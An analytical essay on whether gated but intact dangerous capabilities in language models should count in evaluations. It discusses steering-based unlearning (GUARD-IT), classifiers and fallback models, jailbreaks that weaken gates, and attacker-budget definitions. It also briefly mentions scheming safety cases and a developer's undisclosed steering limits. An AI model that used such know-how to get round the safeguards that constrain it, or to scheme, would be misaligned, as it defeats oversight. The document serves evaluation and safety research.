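# Should gated but intact capabilities count as present in dangerous-capability evaluations?

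## What a gated capability is

A gated capability is a skill that remains in a language model's parameters while some mechanism stops it from showing when people use the model. Companies that build the most advanced models depend on such mechanisms to sell systems that could otherwise help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a model is tested for dangerous skills, it gets different results with the mechanism on and off, and evaluators, companies and regulators disagree about which result should count.

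### A model with two scores

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, a method that produces this situation on a small scale. The researchers tried it on Zephyr-7B, a freely downloadable model with seven billion parameters, and measured the effect with two multiple-choice tests. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), tests hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests general knowledge across dozens of academic and professional subjects.

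GUARD-IT, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, lowered Zephyr's score on the cyber part of WMDP from 43.10 to 26.47 percent. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and the model lost about nine-tenths of its margin over guessing. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.90 to 58.05 percent.

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers its layers compute afresh for each input. GUARD-IT changes only the activations.

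To prepare, the operator collects documents about the material to suppress. A sentence encoder, which is a small separate program, turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its topic. The operator groups the documents by topic, feeds them through the language model and records the activations at one chosen layer. Averaging the activations in each group gives a vector, a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to the group's topic. The operator computes another vector in the same way from ordinary documents to represent the material to preserve. On the Llama models used in most of the experiments, this preparation took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one graphics card.

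When a user sends a query, the encoder converts that too, and the gate compares the result with the centre of each topic group. It reads only the text of the query, never the model's own activations. If the query resembles none of the groups closely enough, the model runs as it always did. If it matches, GUARD-IT averages the vectors of the matching groups, subtracts the part they share with the ordinary-text vector, and rescales the remainder to the typical size of an activation. Call the result v. At the chosen layer, GUARD-IT then replaces the activation h with

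h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

where α sets the strength. The fraction on the right restores the original length, so only the direction of the activation changes. Changes of length tend to upset the layers that follow, and keeping the length fixed helps the model go on writing fluent text. With α at zero, h′ equals h and the original model is back.

The gate matters as much as the rotation. When Turani and colleagues dropped both the gate and the topic groups and steered every input along a single vector, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored zero for usefulness on material it should have kept. When the gate was in place, it fired on 86 percent of questions about the suppressed part of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and on 1 percent of unrelated questions. Wrapping the questions in known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, lowered the 86 percent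 to 74. For the hazardous cyber questions, the paper reports only accuracy, not how often the gate fired.

Turani and colleagues write that under GUARD-IT "the forgotten content stays in the parameters", and that anyone who holds the weights or deletes the stored vectors gets the original model back. (Their conclusion places the content in an external store instead, but that can only describe the vectors, since deleting the store brings the knowledge back.) On this view, Zephyr-7B running under GUARD-IT still has the hazardous knowledge, and its score is 43.10. A person who can only query a hosted copy gets answers barely better than chance, so for that person the knowledge might as well be absent, as long as the gate fires. Whether the knowledge counts as present matters little for Zephyr, a weak model that gets fewer than half the questions right even without the gate, but much more for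 a model that can write working exploits.

### From blocking the output to changing what is stored

GUARD-IT uses a detector to determine when to intervene, then intervenes with a steering step. Other safeguards use different components and range roughly from measures that only block an answer to measures that change what the model stores.

| Measure | Where it acts | Stored weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
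| Detector on inputs or outputs | The prompt, or the finished answer | Unchanged |
| Detector on activations | Reads the model's internal numbers, then blocks or reroutes | Unchanged |
| Added instruction to refuse | The text the model receives | Unchanged |
| Steering | The activations, in mid-computation | Unchanged |
| Refusal training | The weights, in order to change the reply | Changed |
| Unlearning by weight editing | The weights, in order to weaken the knowledge | Changed |
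| Filtering the training data | What the model learns to begin with | Formed without the filtered material |

A gate is any mechanism that acts while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. This includes everything in the table down to steering. Removal changes the weights or the training data so that the capability is hard to recover. Weight editing is meant to remove a capability but may not succeed.

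Detectors do not change the main model's computation. Typically a smaller model labels a prompt or an answer as harmful, and the operator withholds the reply or sends the request elsewhere. A detector that reads activations instead of text is usually called a probe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic for signs of cyber work and a separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags. If the two lead to a block, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most interfaces.

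Steering changes the model's computation more than an instruction to refuse does. In one GUARD-IT experiment, Turani and colleagues kept their gate but replaced the steering rotation with an instruction to decline. On a forgetting score where higher means more forgotten, the instruction scored 0.13 and the rotation 0.68. The score depends on how probable the correct answer is under the model, whether or not the model prints it. The instruction hid the answer but left its probability largely unchanged, while steering lowered it. Both effects end when the operator switches the gate off.

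Commercial developers have also considered steering. Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would limit an earlier Fable model's help with frontier AI development, through methods such as prompt modification and steering vectors, without telling the user. Anthropic dropped this approach within 48 hours, after strong protest. A later Anthropic changelog records the replacement, a fallback to an Opus model.

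Refusal training is a borderline case of gating. Developers adjust the weights until the model itself declines harmful requests, so the training is not strictly a gate. But it is designed to change the model's replies, and the knowledge behind them can remain intact. This is why developers also test helpful-only models, which they train to follow even harmful instructions.

Unlearning usually means editing the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Li and colleagues published one such method, RMU, together with WMDP. Zephyr-7B scores 28.20 on WMDP-Cyber and 57.50 on MMLU with RMU, and 26.47 and 58.05 with GUARD-IT. These scores are too close to show which of the two methods altered the weights. Other weight edits did worse on both benchmarks. SSD, for example, lowered WMDP-Cyber only to 35.00 and lowered MMLU to 40.70. Prompting the model had no useful effect,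 with a WMDP-Cyber score of 44.00. A low score therefore doesn't show where a method falls on the line, and researchers dispute how much even the weight edits erase.

### Evaluations, thresholds and the choice of setting

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how far a model could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it unaided. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, who is pursuing it and with what resources, and which obstacle the model removes. Test scores alone can mislead. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant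 effect on completing the multistage work itself. Evaluators therefore combine question sets like WMDP with longer practical tasks, red teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous help), and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, lists such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. When a model approaches a threshold, the developer generally has to tighten security against theft of the weights and take measures against misuse of the deployed product. Nine of the policies also set conditions for halting deployment plans.

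A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, for example, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make and use them. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches this threshold, but treats the model as if it does. It applies real-time classifiers, controls on who gets exemptions from them, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against weight theft.

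An evaluator can run almost any of these tests with the gates on, for a gated score, or off, for an ungated score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are an unusually clear case because they share the same weights. Fable is available to the general public and has added safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, released in November.

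Anthropic published cyber scores for Mythos 5.1 only from tests run with the safeguards off, because it considers the underlying model's capability most important to its risk assessment. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives the model known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and grades how close it gets to a working exploit. Mythos 5.1 reached full code execution, the top grade, in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5.1. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so Fable's results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

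Gates can also shift scores on harmless work. The software blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable and Mythos score 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks with no cyber content.

Switching the gates off does not bring out everything the weights can do. Mythos 5.1 still refuses some requests because of its training, and refusals tended to lower its results in red teaming, uplift trials and some automated biology tests. Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. An ungated score therefore still depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out a skill through prompting, tools or further training.

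### Three questions behind one word

People who argue over whether a gated model "has" a capability are often answering different questions.

One is what the model can do, which concerns the weights and the effort the evaluators made. For Zephyr-7B the figure is 43.10, and for the weights behind Fable and Mythos 5.1 it includes those 222 exploits. Adding or removing a gate does not change it.

Another is what a given person can get from the deployed system, which varies from person to person even though the weights stay the same. Somebody who asks Fable 5.1 for exploit work gets Opus 4.8 instead. A vetted organisation with access to Mythos 5.1 for security work gets the full skill, and so would a thief who copied the weights and ran them without any classifier. Zephyr has open weights, which anyone can download and alter, so GUARD-IT can protect a hosted copy but not the copies already on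 other people's machines. Turani and colleagues therefore present the method as one for closed weights, where the developer keeps the files and sells only access.

The measurements above inform which safeguards the developer owes but don't settle the question, because two companies could accept every number and still disagree about how much protection is enough. The ungated score bears on how strong security against theft should be, since someone who steals the weights has no reason to keep the gate. The decision to open the product to the public depends more on the gated score and on how reliably the gate activates.

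The word "capability" in a threshold can have any of these meanings, and the choice matters because a gate is often one of the safeguards required when a model crosses the threshold. If an evaluator compares the gated score with the threshold, the safeguard lowers the score that justified installing it. Comparing only the ungated score gives a developer with an excellent gate the same result as a developer with none.

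## Counting the weights or counting the deployed system

An evaluator who has to compare one number with a capability threshold can choose that number in two ways. On the weights view, a gated capability is present, so Zephyr-7B's score on the hazardous cyber questions is 43.10 whether or not GUARD-IT is running. On the deployment view, only what the system can do for its users should count, so the score is 26.47.

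Developers sometimes leave the choice unstated. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) to show that a model was incapable of scheming, or pursuing hidden aims against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails around it. The safety case's conclusion might hold under only one of these readings.

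### The case for counting the weights

The simplest argument for the weights view is that a developer cannot know how strong the safeguards have to be until it knows how dangerous the model is. One company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), follows this order, with "maximal capability evaluations" first and a "safeguards evaluation" afterwards.

If a policy used a model's score with the gate installed to decide whether the model needs a gate, the requirement would keep switching on and off. Suppose a policy required a gate for any model that scores 40 or more on WMDP-Cyber (an invented threshold). Zephyr scores 43.10, so its developer installs GUARD-IT. The score drops to 26.47, and the policy no longer requires a gate. If the developer then removes it, the score returns to 43.10 and the policy requires a gate again.

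A supporter of the deployment view can repair the rule by requiring developers to keep whatever safeguards hold the deployed score under 40. The rule then gives a stable result, and Zephyr keeps its gate. But someone still has to test Zephyr without the gate to find out whether it needs one. A developer could also skip that test and put the strongest gate on every model. Anthropic did something close to this when it gave Mythos 5.1 its safeguards against biological weapons without being sure that the model needed them. As a general policy, this would restrict many harmless models, which supporters of the deployment view want to avoid.

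Gates are also easier to change than weights. Someone running GUARD-IT can switch it off or adjust how closely a query must resemble a suppressed topic to trigger the gate, and either change can alter the gated score without retraining. Commercial operators make such changes too, as when Anthropic withdrew its hidden limits on an earlier Fable model within 48 hours. Even if nobody changes the system, a user with a working jailbreak gets a different result. A gated score therefore describes only the configuration that was tested on a given date and the attacks that were tried.

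A test result for a gated model lapses when the gate changes, just as a building inspector's certificate lapses when the owner takes out the sprinklers. Evaluators could retest the model after each change, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that large studies with human subjects can take months to plan and run. An operator can prepare a gate like GUARD-IT in minutes. An ungated result stays valid longer, because it goes out of date only when someone changes the weights or finds a better way to elicit the capability.

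Comparing models is even harder when their capabilities are gated. A comparison of Fable 5.1's gated cyber score with a competitor's would actually compare Fable's fallback model, Opus 4.8, with whatever the competitor's filter let through. Gating also distorts comparisons over time, because a stricter classifier can lower a new version's score even if the model's underlying skill has improved.

Ungated scores are also hard to compare, because models respond differently to the same prompt and evaluators vary in how hard they try. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best, even if those conditions differ between models, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. By that rule, an evaluator removes a gate for the same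 reason they would fix a badly worded prompt. The comparison still depends on how well evaluators search for those conditions, and a rushed search can make a strong model look weak.

A gate can also hide growth in ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying how often it responds to dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for them. If a model responds to 5 percent of dangerous questions and its accuracy rises from 40 to 80 percent in the next generation, its effective score rises only from 2 to 4 percent. If the safeguards are removed and the model always responds, the score rises from 40 to 80 percent.

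In the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families, the gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions widened with model size. This is weak evidence about gates because it covers only two families, and their safeguards came from ordinary safety training. The multiplication may also overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes.

A gated capability does harm only when the gate fails, but gates sometimes fail, and the damage then depends on what the model can do. A filter that misses one request in a thousand may be good enough for Zephyr and much too weak for a model that can write working exploits. A developer who tracked only the gated score would get little warning that it needed a better filter as the model's capabilities grew.

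Some evaluators ignore output filters but still don't count every capability in the weights. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats such a capability as a potential, separate from realised harm and from any filter applied to the model's output. It defines the capability by how much the model can help a black-box adversary, someone who can send queries but has no access to the weights. Under this definition, an exploit that a filter withholds would count, but a skill that steering suppresses would presumably count only as far as clever prompting could bring it out.

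Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, warns that evaluators create additional risks when they relax safeguards to see what those safeguards suppress, and that a system under test can harm organisations that don't train, evaluate or host it. Tests now often involve agents that retry, use tools and hand work to other agents, so an ungated system may take actions as well as answer questions. Lu recommends nested containment, several different supervisors, an independent verifier, silent monitoring and a coordinated way to shut everything down. These measures make ungated testing more expensive, especially for small outside evaluators, but they don't weaken the reasons for doing it.

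### What a model would do if it tried

The weights view also rests on a distinction between competence and performance, which is where Harding and Sharadin start their analysis of what it means to be able to do something. In their example, a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he hasn't lost the skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the same distinction and cites their analysis.

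It might seem enough to say that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin reject this because success can be a coincidence. A model under instructions to output 57 whatever the question will get "What is 23 + 34?" right without adding anything. They therefore add a condition:

A model is able to do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

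Roughly, a model has a capability if it would succeed at the task if it tried. "Trying" here doesn't imply intentions or a mind, and evaluators can often check for it by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first check because its answer doesn't change.

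This definition favours the weights view in two ways. First, success under one set of conditions is enough, so a model that fails behind a gate but succeeds without it has the capability. Second, evaluators must discard every output that wasn't an attempt before they calculate a success rate. If a classifier blocks every cyber request in a test, there are no attempts to score, so the result is missing data and recording it as zero percent would be a mistake.

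Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter, which stops every harmful output before a user sees it. They conclude that the model keeps its generic ability, while the combination of model and filter lacks a "deployment-specific" one. Their analysis therefore accommodates the deployment view too, and they remark that people often care most about what a model can do where it will be deployed. But they claim that this is a different, narrower ability, and that lacking it doesn't show that the generic one is gone.

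Harding and Sharadin's view has trouble with a case in which refusal training works so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. They admit that people would want to say the training had removed the ability, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They mention a possible amendment, taken from work on human abilities, requiring the model to have a practically available action that would lead to success. For a text model, an action is available to the extent that the model assigns probability to the strings that carry it out.

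That amendment distinguishes between kinds of gate. A skill suppressed by steering is less available to the model than one behind an instruction to decline, because only steering makes the right answer much less probable. Both skills are fully available again once the gate is turned off. The amendment helps the deployment view only if the gate is part of the model rather than part of its surroundings.

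### The packed glass

Harding and Sharadin say that a perfect filter masks the model's ability. The term "mask" comes from a debate about dispositions such as fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a well-known counterexample to defining a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. A glass surrounded by packing material would not break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever. The packing masks the glass's fragility by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the break.

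Philosophers distinguish masks from finks, which remove the disposition itself at the moment of the test. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate both with a fire in a hearth that could burn the house down. A sprinkler that puts out the fire when it gets too hot is a fink. Steel plates that the heat brings down around the hearth are a mask, because the fire burns as strongly as before. A detector that withholds a model's finished answer works like the steel plates, since it acts only when the danger arises and doesn't change what the model computes.

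The philosophers Choi and Gundersen hold instead that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck. It has a different disposition, which is to break when struck without its packing. By this reasoning, Zephyr behind its gate is not disposed to answer hazardous questions, only to answer them when the gate is off.

A common reply compares the packed glass with an unpacked glass that has the same internal structure and is disposed to break when struck. If a thing's dispositions depend only on its internal structure, the packed glass must share that disposition. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a real example of such a pair because they share weights. If Fable's blocks are outside the model, as packing is outside the glass, the model inside Fable can write the same exploits as Mythos. However, philosophers dispute the premise that all dispositions are internal, and the reply works only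 for gates outside the model.

### When the gate acts inside the forward pass

Steering fits the analogy less well than an output filter does. An output filter acts after the model has finished its forward pass, the calculations through all its layers from input to output, while GUARD-IT acts during that pass. Let h(x) be the activation that an input x produces at the chosen layer, and let g stand for all the layers after it. The ungated model computes g(h(x)). When the gate fires, the system computes g(R(h(x))), where R is GUARD-IT's rotation. This changes the next-word probabilities without changing any parameters.

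Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its parameters and architecture, which they treat as equivalent to identifying it by the function it computes. The two go together for an ordinary model, but steering changes the function while leaving Zephyr's parameters the same. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers two definitions of capability that correspond to these two ways of identifying a model. Under the first, which corresponds to the function, a model has a capability such as addition over a set of inputs if it behaves approximately like addition on those inputs. Under the second, which corresponds to the parameters, a model has the capability if it contains any circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active. With steering on, Zephyr loses the hazardous skill by the first definition but may keep it by the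 second.

Harding and Sharadin give a rule for deciding what belongs to the model. If evaluators hold some feature of the setup fixed in every test, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model, and if they vary it, it is a background condition. By this rule GUARD-IT is a background condition for Zephyr, because Turani and colleagues tested the model with and without it. But if a developer never ran an ungated test and let nobody else run one, the gate would become part of the model, and the model would no longer count as having the capability, even though the system had not changed. Harding and Sharadin regard the choice of boundary as largely conventional and judge it by its usefulness to the science of evaluation. Because a developer can exploit this convention, it is a poor way to decide which safeguards the developer owes.

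Handfield and Bird's argument is a more serious challenge to the weights view. They are writing about how people can follow the rule for addition and still make mistakes, but their reasoning is general. For example, a pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to melt down. Boron rods hang outside it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile if radiation rises. The uranium still has the disposition to melt down, but the system made up of the uranium, rods and fail-safe doesn't, as long as the fail-safe works. They argue that an object keeps its disposition only if the protective mechanism is outside it, and lacks the disposition altogether if the mechanism is part of it.

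They make the same point about digestion. Joon is lactose intolerant and mixes the enzyme lactase into his milk, while Jim's body produces the enzyme naturally. It would be absurd to call Jim lactose intolerant but with a built-in antidote.

By this reasoning, both views are true of Zephyr, but they describe different objects. The weights are like the uranium alone, and they have the capability. The weights together with the encoder, the vectors and the rotation are like the uranium with its rods and fail-safe. They lack the capability only to the extent that the gate works, and GUARD-IT's gate missed some of the questions it should have caught.

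Other philosophers think an object can contain its own mask. Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts masks at all should accept internal ones, and Johansen (2025), in *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution*, develops a theory that allows for them. Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. A person can swallow it whole unharmed, but the flesh is still poisonous, and breaking the skin would only reveal this.

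Michael Fara takes a position in between, which Handfield and Bird discuss. Someone who gets stomach aches from lemons can prevent them by drinking milk first. Fara thinks the person still has the disposition, because the milk protects the stomach only for a short time. An operation on the digestive tract that gave lasting protection would remove the disposition. A gate may work for years, like the operation, but its operator can end the protection at any moment by deleting a file. For safety, how easily someone can undo the protection seems more important than how long it has lasted, so a gate is more like the milk. Weight editing, if it works, is closer to the operation.

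This leaves open why the weights, rather than the whole system, should determine what "the model" can do. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. One of their examples is a pocket calculator whose processor can add any two numbers but whose display and memory stop at ten digits. They ask why the processor alone should determine what the calculator is disposed to do, and find that defenders of dispositional accounts have not given a principled reason.

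A practical reason to count what an AI system's weights can do, rather than what the deployed system can do, is that the weights can be separated from the gate. This happens when a thief copies them or when Anthropic runs them behind Mythos's looser gate, whereas nobody can take the part of a brain that does addition and use it elsewhere. The strength of this reason depends on how likely someone is to separate the weights from the gate, which we can't determine through philosophy.

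### The case for counting the deployed system

Supporters of the deployment view can accept that the weights hold the skill and still argue that evaluations should measure the deployed system. Their reason is that harm comes from systems people can use, and a skill that never gets past the gate harms no one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that prompting, retrieval, tool interfaces and users' workflows shape behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess safety apart from them. Good tools can also make a deployed system more dangerous than its weights alone would suggest, so an evaluator who tests only the model can underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it.

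Vaccaro and colleagues turn this thought into a measurement. They want evaluators to compare people who have a model's help with people who have only ordinary resources such as web search, and to report the ratio

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

If people complete 10 percent of a task alone and 50 percent with the model, U is 5. If nobody can do the task unaided and some can with help, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny. Participants should use the same interface they would use in real life. The same weights can then have several values of U, perhaps a low one for a biologist using Fable 5.1 and a high one for a biologist using Mythos 5.1, and on the deployment view that difference is what matters.

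A trial of this kind can miss the people who worry evaluators most, because volunteers with a few hours to spare may never find the jailbreak that a determined attacker would. Vaccaro and colleagues partly address this by asking evaluators to vary the factors most likely to increase harmful use, including training with the model, repeated sessions, better scaffolding and fine-tuning. They also want enough participants to give at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show safety; evaluators must also show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand. Evaluators who followed this advice would need far more evidence than a low gated score. Including fine-tuning also extends the trial beyond the product as ordinary users find it, which moves it some way towards the weights view.

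Another argument is that a hazard label that ignores working safeguards gives companies less reason to pay for them, since a company that spends years on an excellent gate gets the same label as one that does nothing. The usual answer is that safeguards are credited at a later stage. The ungated score determines which safeguards a company must have, and a good gate meets that requirement, so only the careful company can release its product. This answer is sound where the later stage has criteria for judging safeguards. But the framework with the two-step evaluation gives no criteria for deciding whether mitigations are sufficient, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, so a company can't know whether its gate meets the requirement.

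Too much restriction also has drawbacks, because dangerous knowledge in biology and computer security is often useful. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay about large language models (LLMs), recommends removing virology and known classes of software vulnerability, among much else. Yet it makes an exception for AIs that work on cybersecurity, which need to know about vulnerabilities to fix them. It also concedes that removal can't stop a model from helping a criminal while still letting it help a student with a practice hacking contest, since both need the same skill. A developer who can rely on gates can keep the skill in the weights and give vetted defenders access to it, which is roughly how Anthropic treats Mythos.

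Counting gated capabilities as present will usually lead to restrictions on more models, because thresholds exist to trigger restrictions. The label doesn't itself restrict anyone, though, and a regulator could record the ungated score and still allow wide access. It is harder to say how much science and defence would lose. The essay on unlearning doesn't estimate the loss its exception avoids. The gap between Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench suggests some loss to harmless work, but a gate causes that loss, so supporters of gates have to justify it too.

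The deployment view's best philosophical argument is that "recoverable" has no natural limit. With enough training, a developer can give a model almost any skill, including ones it never had. Harding and Sharadin themselves see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. If every skill that further training could produce counted as present, every large model would have nearly every dangerous capability, and a regulator would learn nothing from the label.

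A reader of the unlearning essay raised a version of this worry. Suppose someone removed all knowledge of Harry Potter from a model. The removal might leave a gap so precisely shaped that training on a small amount of Harry Potter text would restore the rest. A test that retrains the model on some facts and checks whether others return would then indicate that the knowledge had been there all along. The essay's author replied that it might be right to count the knowledge as present. If a little fine-tuning can fill the gap, it is hard to be confident that an attacker or a misaligned model couldn't exploit it too.

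Choi has a similar objection to internal masks. If scientists found that every grain of rice contained a lethal compound and its antidote, in a mixture that nobody could separate under normal circumstances, calling rice poisonous would be useless to anyone deciding what to eat. Johansen accepts that the rice would strictly be poisonous, but thinks a host who told his guests it wasn't would be right in the sense that matters to them.

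A supporter of the deployment view could side with the host, but a gated model differs from the rice because its operator can separate the poison from the antidote by changing a setting. The comparison is much better suited to a capability that would take years of work to recover than to one behind a switch.

Harding and Sharadin use the amount of training to keep "recoverable" from covering everything. If a model learns to do something after fine-tuning with very little compute, relative to its original training, they take this as indirect evidence that it already had the ability. The compute needed could then serve as a measure of how hard the capability is to bring out. But this turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, and they don't say how little compute is enough.

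### Who holds the deployment view

Support for the deployment view comes mainly from researchers who want to add to current evaluations. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that modality and access to search affect a model's output, and concludes that safety evaluations should cover how deployed systems behave, including whether their safety mechanisms hold. It recommends testing deployed interfaces as well as APIs, which software uses to query models. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety depends on who uses a system and why, and that benchmark scores often fail to predict how deployed systems perform, but it calls existing evaluations of capabilities and tendencies valuable baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues, who come closest to making the user's gain the main measure, still want one arm of every study to test the AI alone.

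None of these works claims that only the gated score counts. They criticize evaluators who test only an isolated model, and a supporter of the weights view could agree with most of what they recommend. Incentives to count only the gated score are easier to find than arguments for doing so. A developer close to a threshold has an obvious interest in reporting the lower number, whether or not it would defend the practice in print.

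Supporters of the weights view also make some allowance for deployment. Anthropic prioritizes the ungated cyber scores in its risk assessment but also relies on gates when deciding who may use the model. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are specific to a deployment.

### What the two sides share, and what divides them

Both sides can accept every measurement of Zephyr, with and without its gate. They can also agree that a thief gets the weights while a customer gets the deployed system, that evaluators should report both scores where possible, and that a gated score means little unless someone has attacked the gate. Their remaining disagreement is partly about how to use the word "capability" and partly about factual questions.

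The choice between counting the weights and counting the deployed system depends partly on whether suppression ever removes a skill, since a skill that is gone from the weights would not count under the weights view. It also depends on who can get past a gate or obtain the weights, and how hard that is. Another factor is how close ungated tests come to what a determined person could bring out, because testers who make little effort may get a score that is too low even without the gate. The argument about science and defence depends on how much legitimate work the restrictions prevent.

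The two views could lead to similar conclusions, depending on how secure the gate and the weights are. If the gate almost never failed and nobody could take the weights, there would be little practical point in insisting on the ungated score, because it would measure dangerous capabilities that almost no one could use. If an easy jailbreak opened the gate, the deployed system could do nearly everything the weights can do, so evaluators who hold the deployment view would have to report nearly the same score as those who hold the weights view.

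## Counting a capability by attacker and budget

The weights view and the deployment view differ most when a gate is partly effective, and an evaluator can handle that case by measuring how effective it is. A third view is that a capability is present or absent only for a particular person with a particular budget. A model can have a dangerous skill for a thief who has its weights but not for someone typing into a chat window.

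### The definition and an invented example

Let S(a, b) be the best test score that an actor with access a can reach at cost b or less. Access means what the actor can do with the model: send it queries, train it through the developer's fine-tuning service, or run the weights on their own machines. Cost covers what the actor then spends on bringing the skill out, including computing, data and paid help. It excludes the price of getting the access, so a thief's break-in doesn't count towards b. If T is the threshold, the capability is present for that actor when

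S(a, b) ≥ T

S never falls as b rises, because an actor with more money can do whatever a poorer one can. It doesn't fall with wider access either, since someone who holds the weights can also query the model.

Suppose the threshold is 60, a model scores 70 without its gate and 28 with it, and the evaluator sets a budget of $10,000. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Actor | S(a, $10,000) | Verdict |
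| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous user | 31 | Absent |
| Customer with fine-tuning access | 52 | Absent |
| Holder of the weights | 66 | Present |

The anonymous user spends money on jailbreaks that occasionally work, which raises the score only three points above the gated score. The holder of the weights can remove the gate for free but still scores four points below the developer's 70, because the developer used better tools and more attempts than $10,000 will pay for. An evaluator who compared only the ungated score with the threshold would call the capability present for all three, while one who used only the gated score would call it absent for all three.

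The customer's result is the easiest to change. If $50,000 of training would raise the customer's score to 61, the capability counts as present at that budget, even though it is absent at the smaller one. Adding a safety margin m can also change the result, because the test becomes S(a, b) + m ≥ T. A margin of 10 brings the customer to 62, which is over the threshold, but brings the anonymous user only to 41, which is still well below it.

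A margin is useful because evaluators can try only the attacks they know or can invent, so any measured value of S is a lower bound. One successful attack within the budget shows that a capability is present, but "absent" means only that nobody has found such an attack yet.

Security specialists already judge whether model weights are secure relative to particular attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of protection by the attackers that each can probably stop. Level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.

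Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, apply a similar rule to skill removal. They count an edit as successful only if the model's score on the target skill stays at or below a limit under every attack within a budget B. They also take the highest score across question formats, because a model that refuses to name the capital of Canada may still identify Ottawa when asked about each candidate city in turn. The "best test score" in the definition of S also needs to be the highest across question formats, or a developer could lower S by choosing an awkward one.

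### Why the definition needs a budget

S(a, b) includes the budget b because asking only whether an actor could ever recover the skill would not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough compute can train a new model from scratch, so no change to a model's weights makes recovery impossible. As b grows without limit, S(a, b) rises towards the score of the best model that anyone could build, whatever the attacker's access. This is true for a gated model, for a model whose developer removed all virology from the training data, and for an actor who starts with no model.

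Proud and Fram conclude that the practical goal is to make recovering a capability take as many resources as possible without destroying related useful skills. Evaluators can similarly ask how many resources recovery takes.

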